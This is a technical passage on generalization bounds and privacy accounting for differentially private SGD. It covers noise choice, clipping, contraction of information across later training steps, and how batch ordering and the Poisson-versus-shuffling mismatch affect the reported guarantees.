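The corrected term depends on the 2-norm of the shift, so clipping each gradient to a 2-norm of $K$ is enough for a generalization bound with Laplace noise. Pure differential privacy needs a limit on the 1-norm, so the usual Laplace version of DP-SGD clips the 1-norm of each gradient.

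In high dimensions, clipping the 1-norm removes nearly all of the gradient. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a million weights has a 1-norm of 1,000, so clipping the 1-norm to 1 leaves a vector of length 0.001. Raising the threshold to 1,000 leaves the gradient unclipped but requires a thousand times as much noise for the same $\varepsilon$, which *PLRV-O* (2025) suggests is why Laplace noise is so rare in DP-SGD. With a threshold of 1, the generalization bound is very small, about 0.00007 in the running example with $\lambda=7.07$, but only because the model has learned almost nothing from any example.

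In *LAP2*, Mohammady, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on accuracy. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in three ways at the same privacy level: with Gaussian noise, with Laplace noise and 1-norm clipping, and with Laplace noise and ordinary clipping. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes.

| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Gaussian | Laplace, 1-norm clipping | Laplace, ordinary clipping |
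|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 3.42 | 97.27% | 51.82% | 96.82% |
| MNIST, small network | 0.13 | 87.44% | 10.40% | 78.96% |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 0.5 | 96.90% | 47.04% | 98.18% |

With 1-norm clipping and $\varepsilon=0.13$, the network classifies the ten digits no better than random guessing. Ordinary clipping recovers most of the accuracy, and Laplace noise does better than Gaussian noise in the fine-tuning task.

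The last column depends on a new way of accounting for privacy. In a gradient of length at most $C$, the $k$ largest coordinates add up to at most $C\sqrt k$ for every $k$. The vector with coordinates $C(\sqrt i-\sqrt{i-1})$ reaches this limit for every $k$. Mohammady and colleagues show that the privacy loss, summed over the coordinates, is never larger for a real gradient than for this vector, so they compute it only for this vector. For a million weights, the vector's squared length is about $4.5C^2$, so for small shifts the method overstates the privacy loss by a factor of about 4.5, far less than the square root of the dimension.

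The privacy accounting formula for Laplace noise adds up the privacy losses of the coordinates as though a separate random draw decided, for each coordinate, whether the example is in the batch. But a single draw decides this for all the coordinates. When there is little noise, the formula can therefore understate the privacy loss of a gradient spread over many weights, and small accuracy advantages of Laplace over Gaussian noise may partly reflect this error. The generalization bound above is unaffected because it uses fixed batches and needs no privacy accounting.

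### Bounds that use only the largest possible update

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, had already bounded the information step by step. Instead of the variance they used a constant $L$ that the length of every update direction must stay below. When the update is a gradient, such an $L$ exists if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s_t$ added to the $d$ parameters at step $t$, they prove

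$$I(W;S)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{d\,s_t^2}\Big).$$

The proof compares entropies. Given $W_{t-1}$, the next parameters have an average squared distance of at most $\eta_t^2L^2+d\,s_t^2$ from a known point, and among all such distributions a Gaussian has the largest entropy. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves the logarithm. Since $\log(1+x)<x$, the bound on the gap is

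$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{s_t^2}} .$$

In DP-SGD, clipping gives the constant $L=K$, because the average of clipped gradients has length at most $K$. The noise on the parameters has standard deviation $\eta zK/b$, so each term of the sum is $b^2/z^2$. For a single pass, the bound is $\sigma\sqrt b/z$, which is 1.22 in the running example and therefore vacuous. With batches of one example, the bound is $\sigma/z=0.05$, the worst case of the variance bound.

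The extra factor $\sqrt b$ arises because the proof measures the whole batch from a known point instead of from its mean. If all the gradients in a batch point the same way, their average can have length $K$, and the proof counts that full length as information about the data. But the common part of the gradients is the same for any batch, so it contains no information about the examples in it. The sum of $b$ independent gradients has variance $bV_t$ around its mean, so the noisy sum contains at most $bV_t/(2z^2K^2)$ nats of information about the batch, or $V_t/(2z^2K^2)$ for each example.

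Wang and colleagues add that a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all possible weights and examples, so it is the same for a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels, although the second has a much larger generalization gap.

The bound of Pensia and colleagues does cover more algorithms. The output can be any function of all the intermediate parameters, such as their average, and the noisy updates can use momentum. Training can also reuse examples, as long as the choice of examples does not depend on the parameters so far.

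Their proof also extends to non-Gaussian noise, though they warn that the bounds get worse. In high dimensions, the entropy argument breaks down for Laplace noise. At the same standard deviation, Laplace noise has 0.072 nats less entropy per coordinate than Gaussian noise, so for a million weights the proof adds 72,000 nats per step even if the update ignores the data. Measuring how much a shift changes the noise distribution avoids this, because the distribution doesn't change when there is no shift.

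### Matching the noise to the clipping

Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, ask which noise is best when clipping limits a particular norm. They use maximal leakage, which is calculated by taking the highest probability density that any dataset gives each output, integrating over all outputs and taking the logarithm. Maximal leakage is never smaller than the mutual information, and it gives bounds for single runs. When clipping limits the size of each coordinate, uniform noise gives the smallest upper bound on the leakage.

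Uniform noise has finite leakage even though the divergence between two shifted copies of the noise is infinite. If a coordinate of the update lies between $-r$ and $r$ and the noise is uniform between $-h$ and $h$, the output lies in an interval of length $2h+2r$ and its density never exceeds $1/(2h)$. The leakage is therefore $\log(1+r/h)$ per coordinate.

Suppose a model has a million weights and every coordinate of each gradient is limited to 0.001 in absolute value, so the gradient's length is at most 1. Uniform noise with standard deviation 10 has $h=17.3$, and the leakage about one example is at most 58 nats. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 80 nats, so uniform noise is better by this measure. Both values make the bound on the expected gap vacuous, even though the mean-gradient argument shows that the Gaussian step contains at most 0.005 nats about the example.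 Leakage is much larger because it adds up the worst case for each coordinate separately, as if a different example could be the most revealing one for each weight.

For uniform noise, unlike for Laplace noise, the linear dependence is real. If two gradients differ by 0.0014 in each of the million coordinates, the chance that a noisy version of one could also have come from the other is $(1-0.0014/34.6)^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about $10^{-18}$. The total variation distance between the two noisy gradients is therefore almost 1, and the bound is vacuous for any bounded loss.

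## How later noise erases early examples

In the running example, DP-SGD uses the first batch in step 1 and then adds noise 99 more times. It adds no further noise after using the last batch, because training ends with that step. The per-step bound treats both batches alike, because the data-processing inequality guarantees only that later steps add no information about an example. Later steps usually remove some information, and in certain settings we can calculate how much.

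### The contraction factor

Suppose $U$ influences $Y$ only through $X$. A strong data-processing inequality has the form

$$I(U;Y)\le q\,I(U;X),$$

where $q\le1$ depends only on the random step from $X$ to $Y$. One valid $q$ is Dobrushin's coefficient, the largest total variation between the outputs of any two inputs:

$$q=\sup_{x,x'}\mathrm{TV}\big(P_{Y\mid X=x},\,P_{Y\mid X=x'}\big).$$

If two input distributions differ by $\gamma$ in total variation, they share a mass of $1-\gamma$, which the step treats identically. The remaining mass sits on different inputs, but the output distributions from any two inputs overlap by at least $1-q$, so the overall output distributions differ by at most $q\gamma$. Wang and colleagues use the known fact that the same factor $q$ also applies to mutual information and chi-squared divergence.

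Now take a DP-SGD step after the one that used our example. Two parameter vectors in the allowed region are at most $D$ apart, and a clipped update moves each by at most $\eta K$. Just before the noise they are therefore at most $A=D+2\eta K$ apart. Let the Gaussian noise on the parameters have standard deviation $s$ per coordinate. The best way to tell the two cases apart from one noisy draw is to pick the nearer centre, which fails with probability $\bar\Phi(A/2s)$, where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds $x$. The total variation is $1-2\bar\Phi(A/2s)$. Noise of standard deviation 1 on the averaged gradient means $s=\eta$, so

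$$q=1-2\bar\Phi\Big(\frac{D+2\eta K}{2\eta}\Big).$$

For Laplace noise of scale 1 on the averaged gradient, $D$ and $K$ must be 1-norm quantities. Moving the centre by $A$ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{A/\eta}$, so the two distributions overlap by at least $e^{-A/\eta}$ and

$$q=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{D+2\eta K}{\eta}\Big).$$

This factor is larger than it needs to be, and its exponent can be halved. In one coordinate, the overlap of two Laplace densities a distance $v$ apart is exactly $e^{-v/2\eta}$, and the overlap over independent coordinates is at least the product of the overlaps in each coordinate.

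Applying the inequality once per later step gives

$$I(W_T;Z_i)\le q^{\,T-t}\,I(W_t;Z_i)$$

for an example used at step $t$. In the bounds on the gap, each later step then contributes a factor $\sqrt q$ with Kullback–Leibler divergence and $q$ with total variation.

The derivation assumes that projection keeps the parameters in a region of finite diameter, clipping bounds the update, each example enters only one step, and nobody sees any parameters except the final ones. It does not assume convexity. Without projection, two parameter vectors can be arbitrarily far apart, so $q=1$ and only the uncontracted bound remains.

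### From q = 0.87 to q = 1

With $D=1$, $\eta=1$, $K=1$ and unit noise, the argument of $\bar\Phi$ is 1.5 and $q\approx0.87$, so the information about an example halves about every five steps. The sum $\sum_t q^{(T-t)/2}$ never exceeds 14.5, however long training runs. For the 0–1 loss, the mean-gradient constant from the previous section then bounds the gap by $7.2/n$, or 0.00012 for 60,000 examples. Without contraction, the bound would be $1/(2b)$, or 0.00083 for batches of 600, regardless of the number of examples.

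Now let $D=10$ and $\eta=0.1$. The argument is 51, and $1-q$ is below $10^{-566}$, so the factor is less than 1 but has no practical effect. The table shows how abruptly the effect disappears.

| Argument of $\bar\Phi$ | $1-q$ | Steps until the information halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.13 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 260 |
| 4 | 0.00006 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 1.2 million |
| 51 | below $10^{-566}$ | more than $10^{565}$ |

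The penalty for distance is smaller with Laplace noise, since the exponent is linear in $A$ instead of quadratic. But in the second case, the published factor for Laplace noise gives $1-q\approx5\times10^{-45}$, which is no more useful.

Both cases assume unit noise on the averaged gradient, meaning $z=b$ when $K=1$. For general DP-SGD noise, the argument becomes

$$\frac bz\Big(1+\frac{D}{2\eta K}\Big).$$

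In the running example $b/z=60$, so the argument is at least 60 for any $D$ and $\eta$. Part of this comes from looseness in the proof. Later batches are independent of the example, so we can hold them fixed, and for a smooth convex loss with a small learning rate, a step on a fixed batch never moves two parameter vectors further apart. This removes the 1 from the parentheses. But reducing the argument to 2 would still require $D=\eta/15$, a region much smaller than one full clipped step.

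The outlook for neural networks is worse. Most DP-SGD runs do not project, and projecting onto a region small enough for contraction would ruin the model. Changing a million weights by 0.01 each moves the parameter vector a distance of 10, so a region with $D=10$ is already tight for a network of that size. Contraction would require a diameter of at most a few times the noise in one coordinate, but with a million weights the whole noise vector is about a thousand times as long as the noise in one coordinate. Every step would therefore push the parameters to the boundary in a random direction.

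Federated training weakens the factor further because several devices run the noisy steps at once. Wang and colleagues multiply the argument by the square root of the number of devices per round. In the first case above, ten devices raise the argument from 1.5 to 4.7, so the information takes about 330,000 steps to halve.

### Following one push through the later steps

Dobrushin's coefficient compares parameters at opposite ends of the region, but leaving out one example changes the parameters after its step by at most $\eta K/b$. Later noise only has to mask this small difference. In 2018, Feldman, Mironov, Talwar and Thakurta built a privacy analysis on this idea, which they named privacy amplification by iteration. *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2022) restates it in a form that also gives a generalization bound.

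Let one step stretch the distance between two parameter vectors by a factor of at most $c$, with the batch held fixed. The noise at each step can hide part of the remaining difference. Hiding a distance $a$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ costs $a^2/(2s^2)$ nats. Whatever a step leaves unhidden, the next step stretches by $c$ before adding its own noise. All of the difference must be gone by the end, so the amounts $a_0,a_1,\dots$ hidden at successive steps must satisfy

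$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-t}c^{-j}a_j=\frac{\eta K}{b}.$$

The cost is quadratic, so it is cheaper to spread the difference over many steps. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD Without Convexity and Smoothness*, find the cheapest split with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For one example in a single pass, the same calculation gives

$$I(W_T;Z_i)\le\frac{1}{2z^2}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{T-t}c^{-2j}\Big)^{-1}.$$

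This bound depends on $c$ and does not involve a diameter. A loss is $M$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance the parameters move. For a convex, $M$-smooth loss and $\eta\le2/M$, a gradient step does not stretch distances, so $c=1$. If the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some fixed positive amount everywhere, $c$ is below 1. For a smooth loss without convexity, $c=1+\eta M$.

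The table applies the formula to the running example with the 0–1 loss. Ignoring later noise, the limit on the gap is 0.05.

| Stretch per step $c$ | Share of the first batch's information left after 100 steps | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (strongly convex) | 0.3% | 0.0078 |
| 1 (convex) | 1% | 0.0093 |
| 1.01 | 2.3% | 0.011 |
| 1.1 | 17% | 0.022 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.043 |

In the convex case, the information about an example is inversely proportional to the number of noisy steps, counting from the step that uses it. The limit on the gap therefore falls like $1/\sqrt T$. With ten times as much data and the same batch size and $z$, this limit drops from 0.0093 to 0.0031, while the uncontracted limit stays at 0.05. The earlier construction with one private feature per example is consistent with the new limit. With a linear loss, which is convex and smooth, its gap over 100 steps is 0.004,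 a little under half the limit.

When $c$ exceeds 1, the sum converges and some information remains after any amount of later noise. At $c=1.1$, 17% remains, and another thousand steps would not lower that share.

These gains do not improve the worst-case privacy guarantee of a single pass in fixed order, because that guarantee must also hold for examples in the last batch, which are protected only by their own step's noise. The generalization gap is an average over examples, so the gains for early examples still tighten its bound.

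Clipping causes a difficulty here because clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any convex loss. Generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, are an exception. Their gradient is the input vector multiplied by a number that rises with the model's score. Clipping caps that number, but it still never decreases as the score rises, so the clipped gradient is the gradient of another convex loss. For two-class logistic regression on images scaled to length 1, $M$ is at most $\tfrac14$, and the convex row holds for any learning rate up to 8.

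A deep network has no such guarantee. With ReLU units, its gradient jumps when a unit switches on, so no finite $M$ exists and the formula gives no reduction. Chien and Li weaken smoothness to Hölder continuity, which lets the gradient change by up to a constant times a fractional power of the distance. They estimate such constants for a two-layer network but do not claim that networks satisfy the condition in general. They also cite a 2024 result by Annamalai that hiding the intermediate parameters brings no privacy benefit for some non-convex losses. According to Altschuler and Talwar, the obstacle is the boundary between two valleys of the loss, where a tiny early push can determine which valley training ends in, and later noise within that valley does not undo the effect.

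### Privacy loss that stops growing

The same tools limit the privacy loss of long runs that reuse the data. Composition adds up the loss of every step, so its total grows forever. Altschuler and Talwar showed that for convex, smooth losses on a bounded region, the true loss of the last parameters levels off. In DP-SGD's notation, with random batches, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is at most a constant times

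$$\frac{\alpha\,b^2}{n^2z^2}\,\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{Dn}{\eta K}\Big\}.$$

The proof analyses only a final window of steps. However long training has run, two runs on neighbouring datasets are at most $D$ apart at the start of the window. Part of the noise in the window hides that distance, and the privacy loss from this part shrinks as the window grows. The rest hides the difference between the two runs' gradients, and its privacy loss grows with the window. The two losses are equal at a window of about $Dn/(\eta K)$ steps. A matching lower bound, proved by comparing two random walks on an interval of length $D$, one symmetric and one with a slight drift, shows that the formula is right up to a constant.

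The ceiling falls like $1/n$ at fixed $b$ and $z$, so the resulting bound on the generalization gap falls like $1/\sqrt n$ however long training continues. But few runs are long enough to reach the ceiling. With 60,000 examples, $D=1$ and $\eta=K=1$, it takes effect after about 60,000 steps, or 600 passes in batches of 600. With $D=10$ and $\eta=0.1$, it takes effect after 60,000 passes. The theorem also requires $z$ above about 11.3, slightly more than in the running example, though Altschuler and Talwar's version for batches in a fixed cycle has no such condition.

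Later work removed convexity, at a price. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, need only clipping and projection. They replace total variation with the hockey-stick divergence, which measures $\delta$ directly for a chosen $\varepsilon$. Their contraction factor $\theta$ depends on the same $D+2\eta K$ and equals Dobrushin's coefficient at $\varepsilon=0$. If each step includes an example with probability $p$, then for any number of steps

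$$\delta\le\frac{p\,\theta}{1-(1-p)\,\theta}.$$

In their worked case, with $D=3$ and $\varepsilon=3$, this ceiling is about 0.0014. In that case, however, a clipped gradient moves the parameters by at most 0.02 per step, while the noise has standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. At the running example's noise level, $\theta$ is almost 1 and the ceiling is $\delta=1$, which gives no guarantee.

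Chien and Li's bound for long runs also levels off without convexity, but as the solution of an optimization problem. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, give a closed form for smooth losses. Its ceiling is a constant times

$$\alpha\,(1+\eta M)^2\Big(\frac{bD}{\eta zK}\Big)^2 .$$

The ceiling does not depend on the number of examples, because it is essentially the privacy loss when the noise of one last step must hide the whole region. With $D=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the running example gives at least 360,000 nats, before including the constant. Under convexity, the ceiling becomes linear in $D$ and inversely proportional to $n$. A paper from October 2026, *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, still proves its guarantee for the last parameters only for strongly convex generalized linear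 models.

### Langevin dynamics without a bounded region

Most generalization bounds for Langevin dynamics, whose noise here has variance $2\eta/\beta$ at inverse temperature $\beta$, grow with the number of steps. Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, prove one that does not, and they allow random batches that reuse examples. In place of a bounded region they assume dissipativity:

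$$\nabla f(w,Z)\cdot w\ \ge\ m\lVert w\rVert^2-a$$

for some positive $m$ and $a$, where $f$ is the training loss. Far from the origin, the gradient step then pulls the parameters back. They also assume a smooth training loss, a sub-Gaussian evaluation loss, a Gaussian starting point, $\beta\ge2/m$ and a small enough learning rate.

Their proof compares runs on two independent datasets. Each step multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of parameters by a factor below 1, then adds an amount proportional to $\eta$. The total levels off like a geometric series, so $I(W_T;S)$ stays below a constant, and the gap is of order

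$$\sqrt{\frac{\min(\eta T,1)}{n}} .$$

An earlier time-independent bound by Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) makes the same two assumptions about the training loss, but it contains a term in $1/\sqrt\eta$, so it diverges as the learning rate $\eta$ approaches zero.

The influence of early examples can fade extremely slowly. For a loss bounded by $C$ plus a weight penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$, Futami and Fujisawa find that, in the continuous-time limit, the divergence shrinks at the rate $\tfrac14\lambda e^{-8\beta C}$. Matching the running example's noise at $\eta=0.1$ gives $\beta=72{,}000$. With $C=1$, the exponent is $-576{,}000$, so the divergence barely shrinks in any feasible training time. If the loss is strongly convex, the rate no longer has this exponential factor.

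Clipping also conflicts with dissipativity, because a clipped gradient has length at most $K$ and its pull towards the origin can't grow with distance. Weight decay applied after clipping restores a pull that grows with distance, and it uses no data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. It also helps the push argument, because a decay of $\lambda$ per step lowers the stretch for a smooth non-convex loss from $1+\eta M$ to $1-\lambda+\eta M$. A decay of $\eta M$ brings the stretch back to 1, but for a sharply curved loss that is strong enough to restrict what the model can learn.

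### Checkpoints and averages

Everything above concerns the last parameters alone. If the developer releases every checkpoint, then

$$I(W_1,\dots,W_T;Z_i)\ \ge\ I(W_t;Z_i),$$

and no amount of later noise helps, because $W_t$ is there for anyone to inspect. The bound for the running example returns to 0.05. Releasing fewer checkpoints costs less. In a single pass, the information about an example freezes at the first checkpoint after its use, since later ones depend on the example only through that one. With a checkpoint every ten steps and $c=1$, the limit is 0.025, between the 0.0093 for the last parameters and the 0.05 for all of them.

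Choosing the best checkpoint on validation data or averaging the parameters over training has the same effect on the guarantee, because the resulting model depends on parameters from throughout training. Wang and colleagues lose the decay factor when they extend their analysis to such outputs, and the bound of Pensia and colleagues has no such factor. Altschuler and Talwar note that when batches are used in a fixed cycle, the averaged parameters are provably less private than the last ones.

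A less private output can have a smaller gap. With the linear loss and one private feature per example, averaging the parameters over the 100 steps triples the information about the first batch, because that batch's push is in every term of the average. But the last batch's push is in only one of the 100 terms, and over all examples the gap falls slightly, from 0.0040 to 0.0035.

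## Which data order each bound allows

The single-pass bounds apply only if the weights at the start of each step are independent of the examples used in that step. Most DP-SGD runs go through the data many times, so this holds at most during the first pass. The table lists the common ways to form batches.

| Order | Are the weights independent of the next example? | Proofs that apply |
|---|---|---|
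| Fixed disjoint batches, one pass | yes, at every step | all single-pass proofs |
| One random shuffle, one pass | yes, at every step | the same, with the same expected gap |
| Same order in every epoch (cyclic) | first epoch only | chain rule over all uses |
| New shuffle in every epoch | first epoch only | chain rule, with the shuffles held fixed |
| Poisson subsampling | until the example's first use | chain rule, or the smaller sampling bound |
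| Independent batches of fixed size | until the example's first use | chain rule, or a slightly larger sampling bound |

All of these proofs also assume that the examples are independent of each other.

### The step that fails in the second epoch

Suppose the running example continues for a second epoch in the same order, so that steps 1 and 101 both use the training example $Z$. The weights $W_{100}$ then already depend on $Z$ through step 1, so in the single-pass comparison with a fresh example, the two copies of step 101 can't start from the same weights.

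The proof also relies on the chain

$$Z\to W_t\to W_{t+1}\to\dots\to W_T,$$

in which the later weights depend on $Z$ only through $W_t$. At step 101 the gradient of $Z$ enters again, so $W_{101}$ depends on $Z$ even when $W_{100}$ is known. The data-processing inequality and the contraction factor both need the chain, and neither can carry a bound across a step that uses $Z$ again.

A single-pass bound can fail when training reuses examples. Suppose we train a model with a linear loss on the earlier construction, which has one private feature per example, using all 60,000 examples at every step with $z=10$. After one step the gap is 0.040, under the single-pass limit of 0.05. After 20 steps, each weight has received 20 pushes of one unit and noise of standard deviation $10\sqrt{20}$, and the gap is 0.17, above that limit.

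### Counting every use

Wang and colleagues repair the proof with the chain rule of mutual information. They state the result for Langevin dynamics, but the argument carries over to DP-SGD. Write $Z_{-i}$ for all examples except $Z_i$. Adding more variables can't reduce information, so

$$I(W_T;Z_i)\le I(W_1,\dots,W_T,Z_{-i};Z_i)=I(Z_{-i};Z_i)+\sum_{t=1}^T I\big(W_t;Z_i\mid W_1,\dots,W_{t-1},Z_{-i}\big).$$

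The first term is zero if the examples are independent. In the sum, the earlier weights and all other examples are given. A step that does not use $Z_i$ then adds only fresh noise, and its term is zero. In a step that does use $Z_i$, the only unknown besides the noise is the clipped gradient $\bar g_{i,t}$, so the step is a Gaussian channel with that gradient as its input. If $\mathcal T_i$ is the set of steps that use $Z_i$, then

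$$I(W_T;Z_i)\le\frac{1}{2z^2K^2}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T_i}\mathbb E\lVert\bar g_{i,t}-c_t\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $c_t$ can be any vector computed from the earlier weights and the other examples. The proof never needs $W_{t-1}$ to be independent of $Z_i$.

With $c_t=0$, this limits the gap after $E$ epochs to $\sigma\sqrt E/z$, the same limit that privacy accounting gives with the example left out. For the 0–1 loss in the running example, the limit is 0.05 after one epoch, 0.11 after five and 0.22 after twenty.

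A better choice for $c_t$ is the mean gradient of the other $b-1$ examples in the batch. The average of the squared distances over the batch is then the within-batch variance $\hat V_t$ multiplied by $b/(b-1)$, which is 1.0017 for $b=600$. The estimate from the single pass therefore still works in later epochs, even though the batch is no longer a fresh sample. Averaged over runs, the limit becomes

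$$\frac{\sigma}{zK}\sqrt{\frac{b}{b-1}\sum_{\text{epochs}}\text{average of }\hat V_t\text{ in that epoch}} .$$

This bound can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt E$. If the variance is $K^2$ in the first epoch, $K^2/4$ in the next four and $K^2/25$ in the remaining fifteen, the sum is $2.6K^2$ and the bound after twenty epochs is 0.08 instead of 0.22. Wang and colleagues trained networks with Langevin dynamics until they fitted every training label. In those experiments, the variance became negligible near convergence and the bound levelled off.

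Their published version treats each recurring batch as a single data point. The average loss on a batch has sub-Gaussian constant $\sigma/\sqrt b$, and the variance of the batch gradient replaces the variance of a single gradient.

The repair removes the contraction factor from the bound. The repaired bound covers the whole sequence of weights, so later noise can't lower it, just as when every checkpoint is released. The factor still applies after an example's last use, but in the running example it is practically 1.

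For smooth convex losses, the push argument from the previous section recovers much more. In cyclic order with $S=n/b$ steps per epoch, the noise has $S$ steps to hide each push before the next one arrives, at a cost of $1/(2z^2S)$ nats. Only the last push has fewer steps left, so an example at position $p$ in the order satisfies

$$I(W_T;Z_i)\le\frac1{2z^2}\Big(\frac{E-1}{S}+\frac1{S-p+1}\Big).$$

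Averaged over positions, the limits for 1, 5 and 20 epochs are 0.0093, 0.014 and 0.024. Altschuler and Talwar prove that the worst-case privacy loss also levels off with cyclic batches. Early in training, this loss is unavoidably higher than with random batches, because a sensitive example may be in a batch the run has just used.

### Holding random batches fixed

When the batches are random, we can analyse the run for one fixed choice of batches and then average over the choices. If $\mathcal B$ lists the batches, then

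$$\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\big]=\mathbb E_{\mathcal B}\Big[\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W_T)-L_S(W_T)\mid\mathcal B\big]\Big].$$

The only requirement is that the batches are chosen independently of the data. The examples are then still independent draws once $\mathcal B$ is fixed, and the chain-rule bound applies to the inner average. This covers new shuffles in every epoch, Poisson subsampling and independent batches. It also covers data loaders that shuffle only within a limited buffer, which have no dedicated privacy analysis. It does not cover training that picks examples by their current loss, because those batches carry information about the data.

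Under Poisson subsampling, each example is used a random number of times. In one epoch's worth of steps, about 37% of the examples are never used, and these contribute nothing to the gap. Averaging $\sqrt{\text{uses}}$ over all examples, including the unused ones, gives a limit of 0.039 on the gap for the running example, compared with 0.05 for fixed batches.

Holding the batches fixed gives a valid but unnecessarily loose bound, because the bound then includes information about which batch an example was in, and the final model's loss on that example does not depend on this. For a single pass over the data, we can remove this looseness.

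If the examples are independent draws, shuffling them once before training does not change the distribution of the model or of its training error. The expected gap is therefore the same for a fixed order and for one random shuffle, and a proof for the fixed order can treat an example's position as unknown. Let $P_t$ be the joint distribution of the weights at all steps and an example from batch $t$, and let $Q$ be the distribution with a fresh example in its place. The expected gap is the difference between the expected loss of the final weights under $Q$ and under the average of $P_1,\dots,P_T$.

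The ratio $P_t/Q$ involves only the random transition at step $t$, because every other batch consists of fresh data. Given the weights before step $t$, this ratio averages to 1. The deviations $P_s/Q-1$ and $P_t/Q-1$ are therefore uncorrelated for different steps, so the cross terms vanish and

$$\chi^2\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TP_t\ \Big\Vert\ Q\Big)=\frac1{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^T\chi^2(P_t\Vert Q).$$

The squared distance between two independent clipped gradients is at most $4K^2$ and averages at most $2K^2$, so each term is at most $\tfrac12(e^{4/z^2}-1)$, which is 0.0204 at $z=10$. The gap for the 0–1 loss is then at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{0.0204/100}=0.0071$, a seventh of the 0.05 that the per-example bounds give. This bound does not require convexity and holds even if the developer releases every checkpoint.

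The exponential makes this argument useless at low noise. At $z=1$ the limit is 0.26, and at $z=0.5$ it is vacuous for 100 steps. The argument also fails in the second epoch, for the same reason the single-pass chain does.

### What Poisson subsampling adds

Poisson subsampling gives a similar saving in runs of any length. At each step, every example enters the batch with probability $p=b/n$, independently of the other examples and of all earlier steps. Now compare a run with example $Z_i$ to a run that leaves it out, keeping the other examples and their batches the same. In the worst case, the noisy sum at a step has the distribution

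$$(1-p)\,\mathcal N(0,z^2)+p\,\mathcal N(1,z^2)$$

with the example and $\mathcal N(0,z^2)$ without it, measured along its gradient in units of $K$. For large $z$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is about

$$\tfrac12\,p^2\big(e^{1/z^2}-1\big).$$

In the running example, $p=0.01$ and this is $5.0\times10^{-7}$ nats per step. Someone who knew the batches could learn $p/(2z^2)=5\times10^{-5}$ nats on average, a hundred times as much. Because the example's participation at each step is independent of the past, the mixture has the same weights at every step and the divergences add across steps. After $E$ epochs, the gap is at most about $\frac{\sigma}{z}\sqrt{Eb/n}$.

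Privacy accounting for Poisson subsampling starts from the same pair of distributions. The resulting $\varepsilon$ has no closed form, so accountants compute it numerically. For a fixed order, $\varepsilon$ has an exact formula because $E$ epochs are equivalent to a single Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier $z/\sqrt E$. The table uses $\delta=10^{-5}$ and neighbouring datasets in which one example's gradient is set to zero.

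| Epochs | $\varepsilon$, fixed order | $\varepsilon$, Poisson | Gap limit, counting every use | Gap limit, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.067 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.022 |

The Poisson bounds are nearly as small as possible. In the construction with one private feature per example and a linear loss, the gaps after 1, 5 and 20 epochs are 0.0040, 0.0089 and 0.018. Training in a fixed order gives almost the same gaps there, so most of the difference between the last two columns comes from the proofs rather than from the models.

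Independent batches of exactly 600 examples give a slightly weaker bound because including one example pushes another out of the batch, so the sum can change by $2K$ instead of $K$. At $z=10$ this raises the information by only about 5%, but the difference grows quickly as the noise falls.

### Code that shuffles, accountants that assume Poisson

Poisson subsampling produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for compilers and for chips that need fixed shapes, and it requires random access to the whole dataset. Most DP-SGD code therefore shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that state-of-the-art implementations often do this but report guarantees for Poisson subsampling. Abadi and colleagues did the same when they introduced DP-SGD, permuting the examples for efficiency but analysing independent sampling because it was easier.

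Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, measured the error from using Poisson accounting for shuffled batches in one epoch of 10,000 steps at $\delta=10^{-6}$. With a noise multiplier of 0.5, a tight accountant for Poisson subsampling gives $\varepsilon<1.96$, but the same training with shuffled batches has $\varepsilon>10.99$, almost as high as the 11.0 for a fixed order. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, $\varepsilon$ is below 0.031 for Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 for shuffled batches.

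Their lower bound comes from a dataset in which every example is $-1$ except one, which is $+1$ in one version and absent in the other. All batches have the same size $b$, so every batch without the exceptional example sums to $-b$. The batch that contains it has a higher sum, so at low noise an attacker can identify that batch. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) attributes this to a dependence between rounds, which shuffling creates and Poisson subsampling does not.

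Chua and colleagues prove that, for large enough $\varepsilon$, Poisson subsampling gives a larger $\delta$, and so weaker privacy, than a fixed order, because it can pick the same example several times. But practitioners usually report $\varepsilon$ in the range where the Poisson accountant underestimates the privacy loss for shuffled data.

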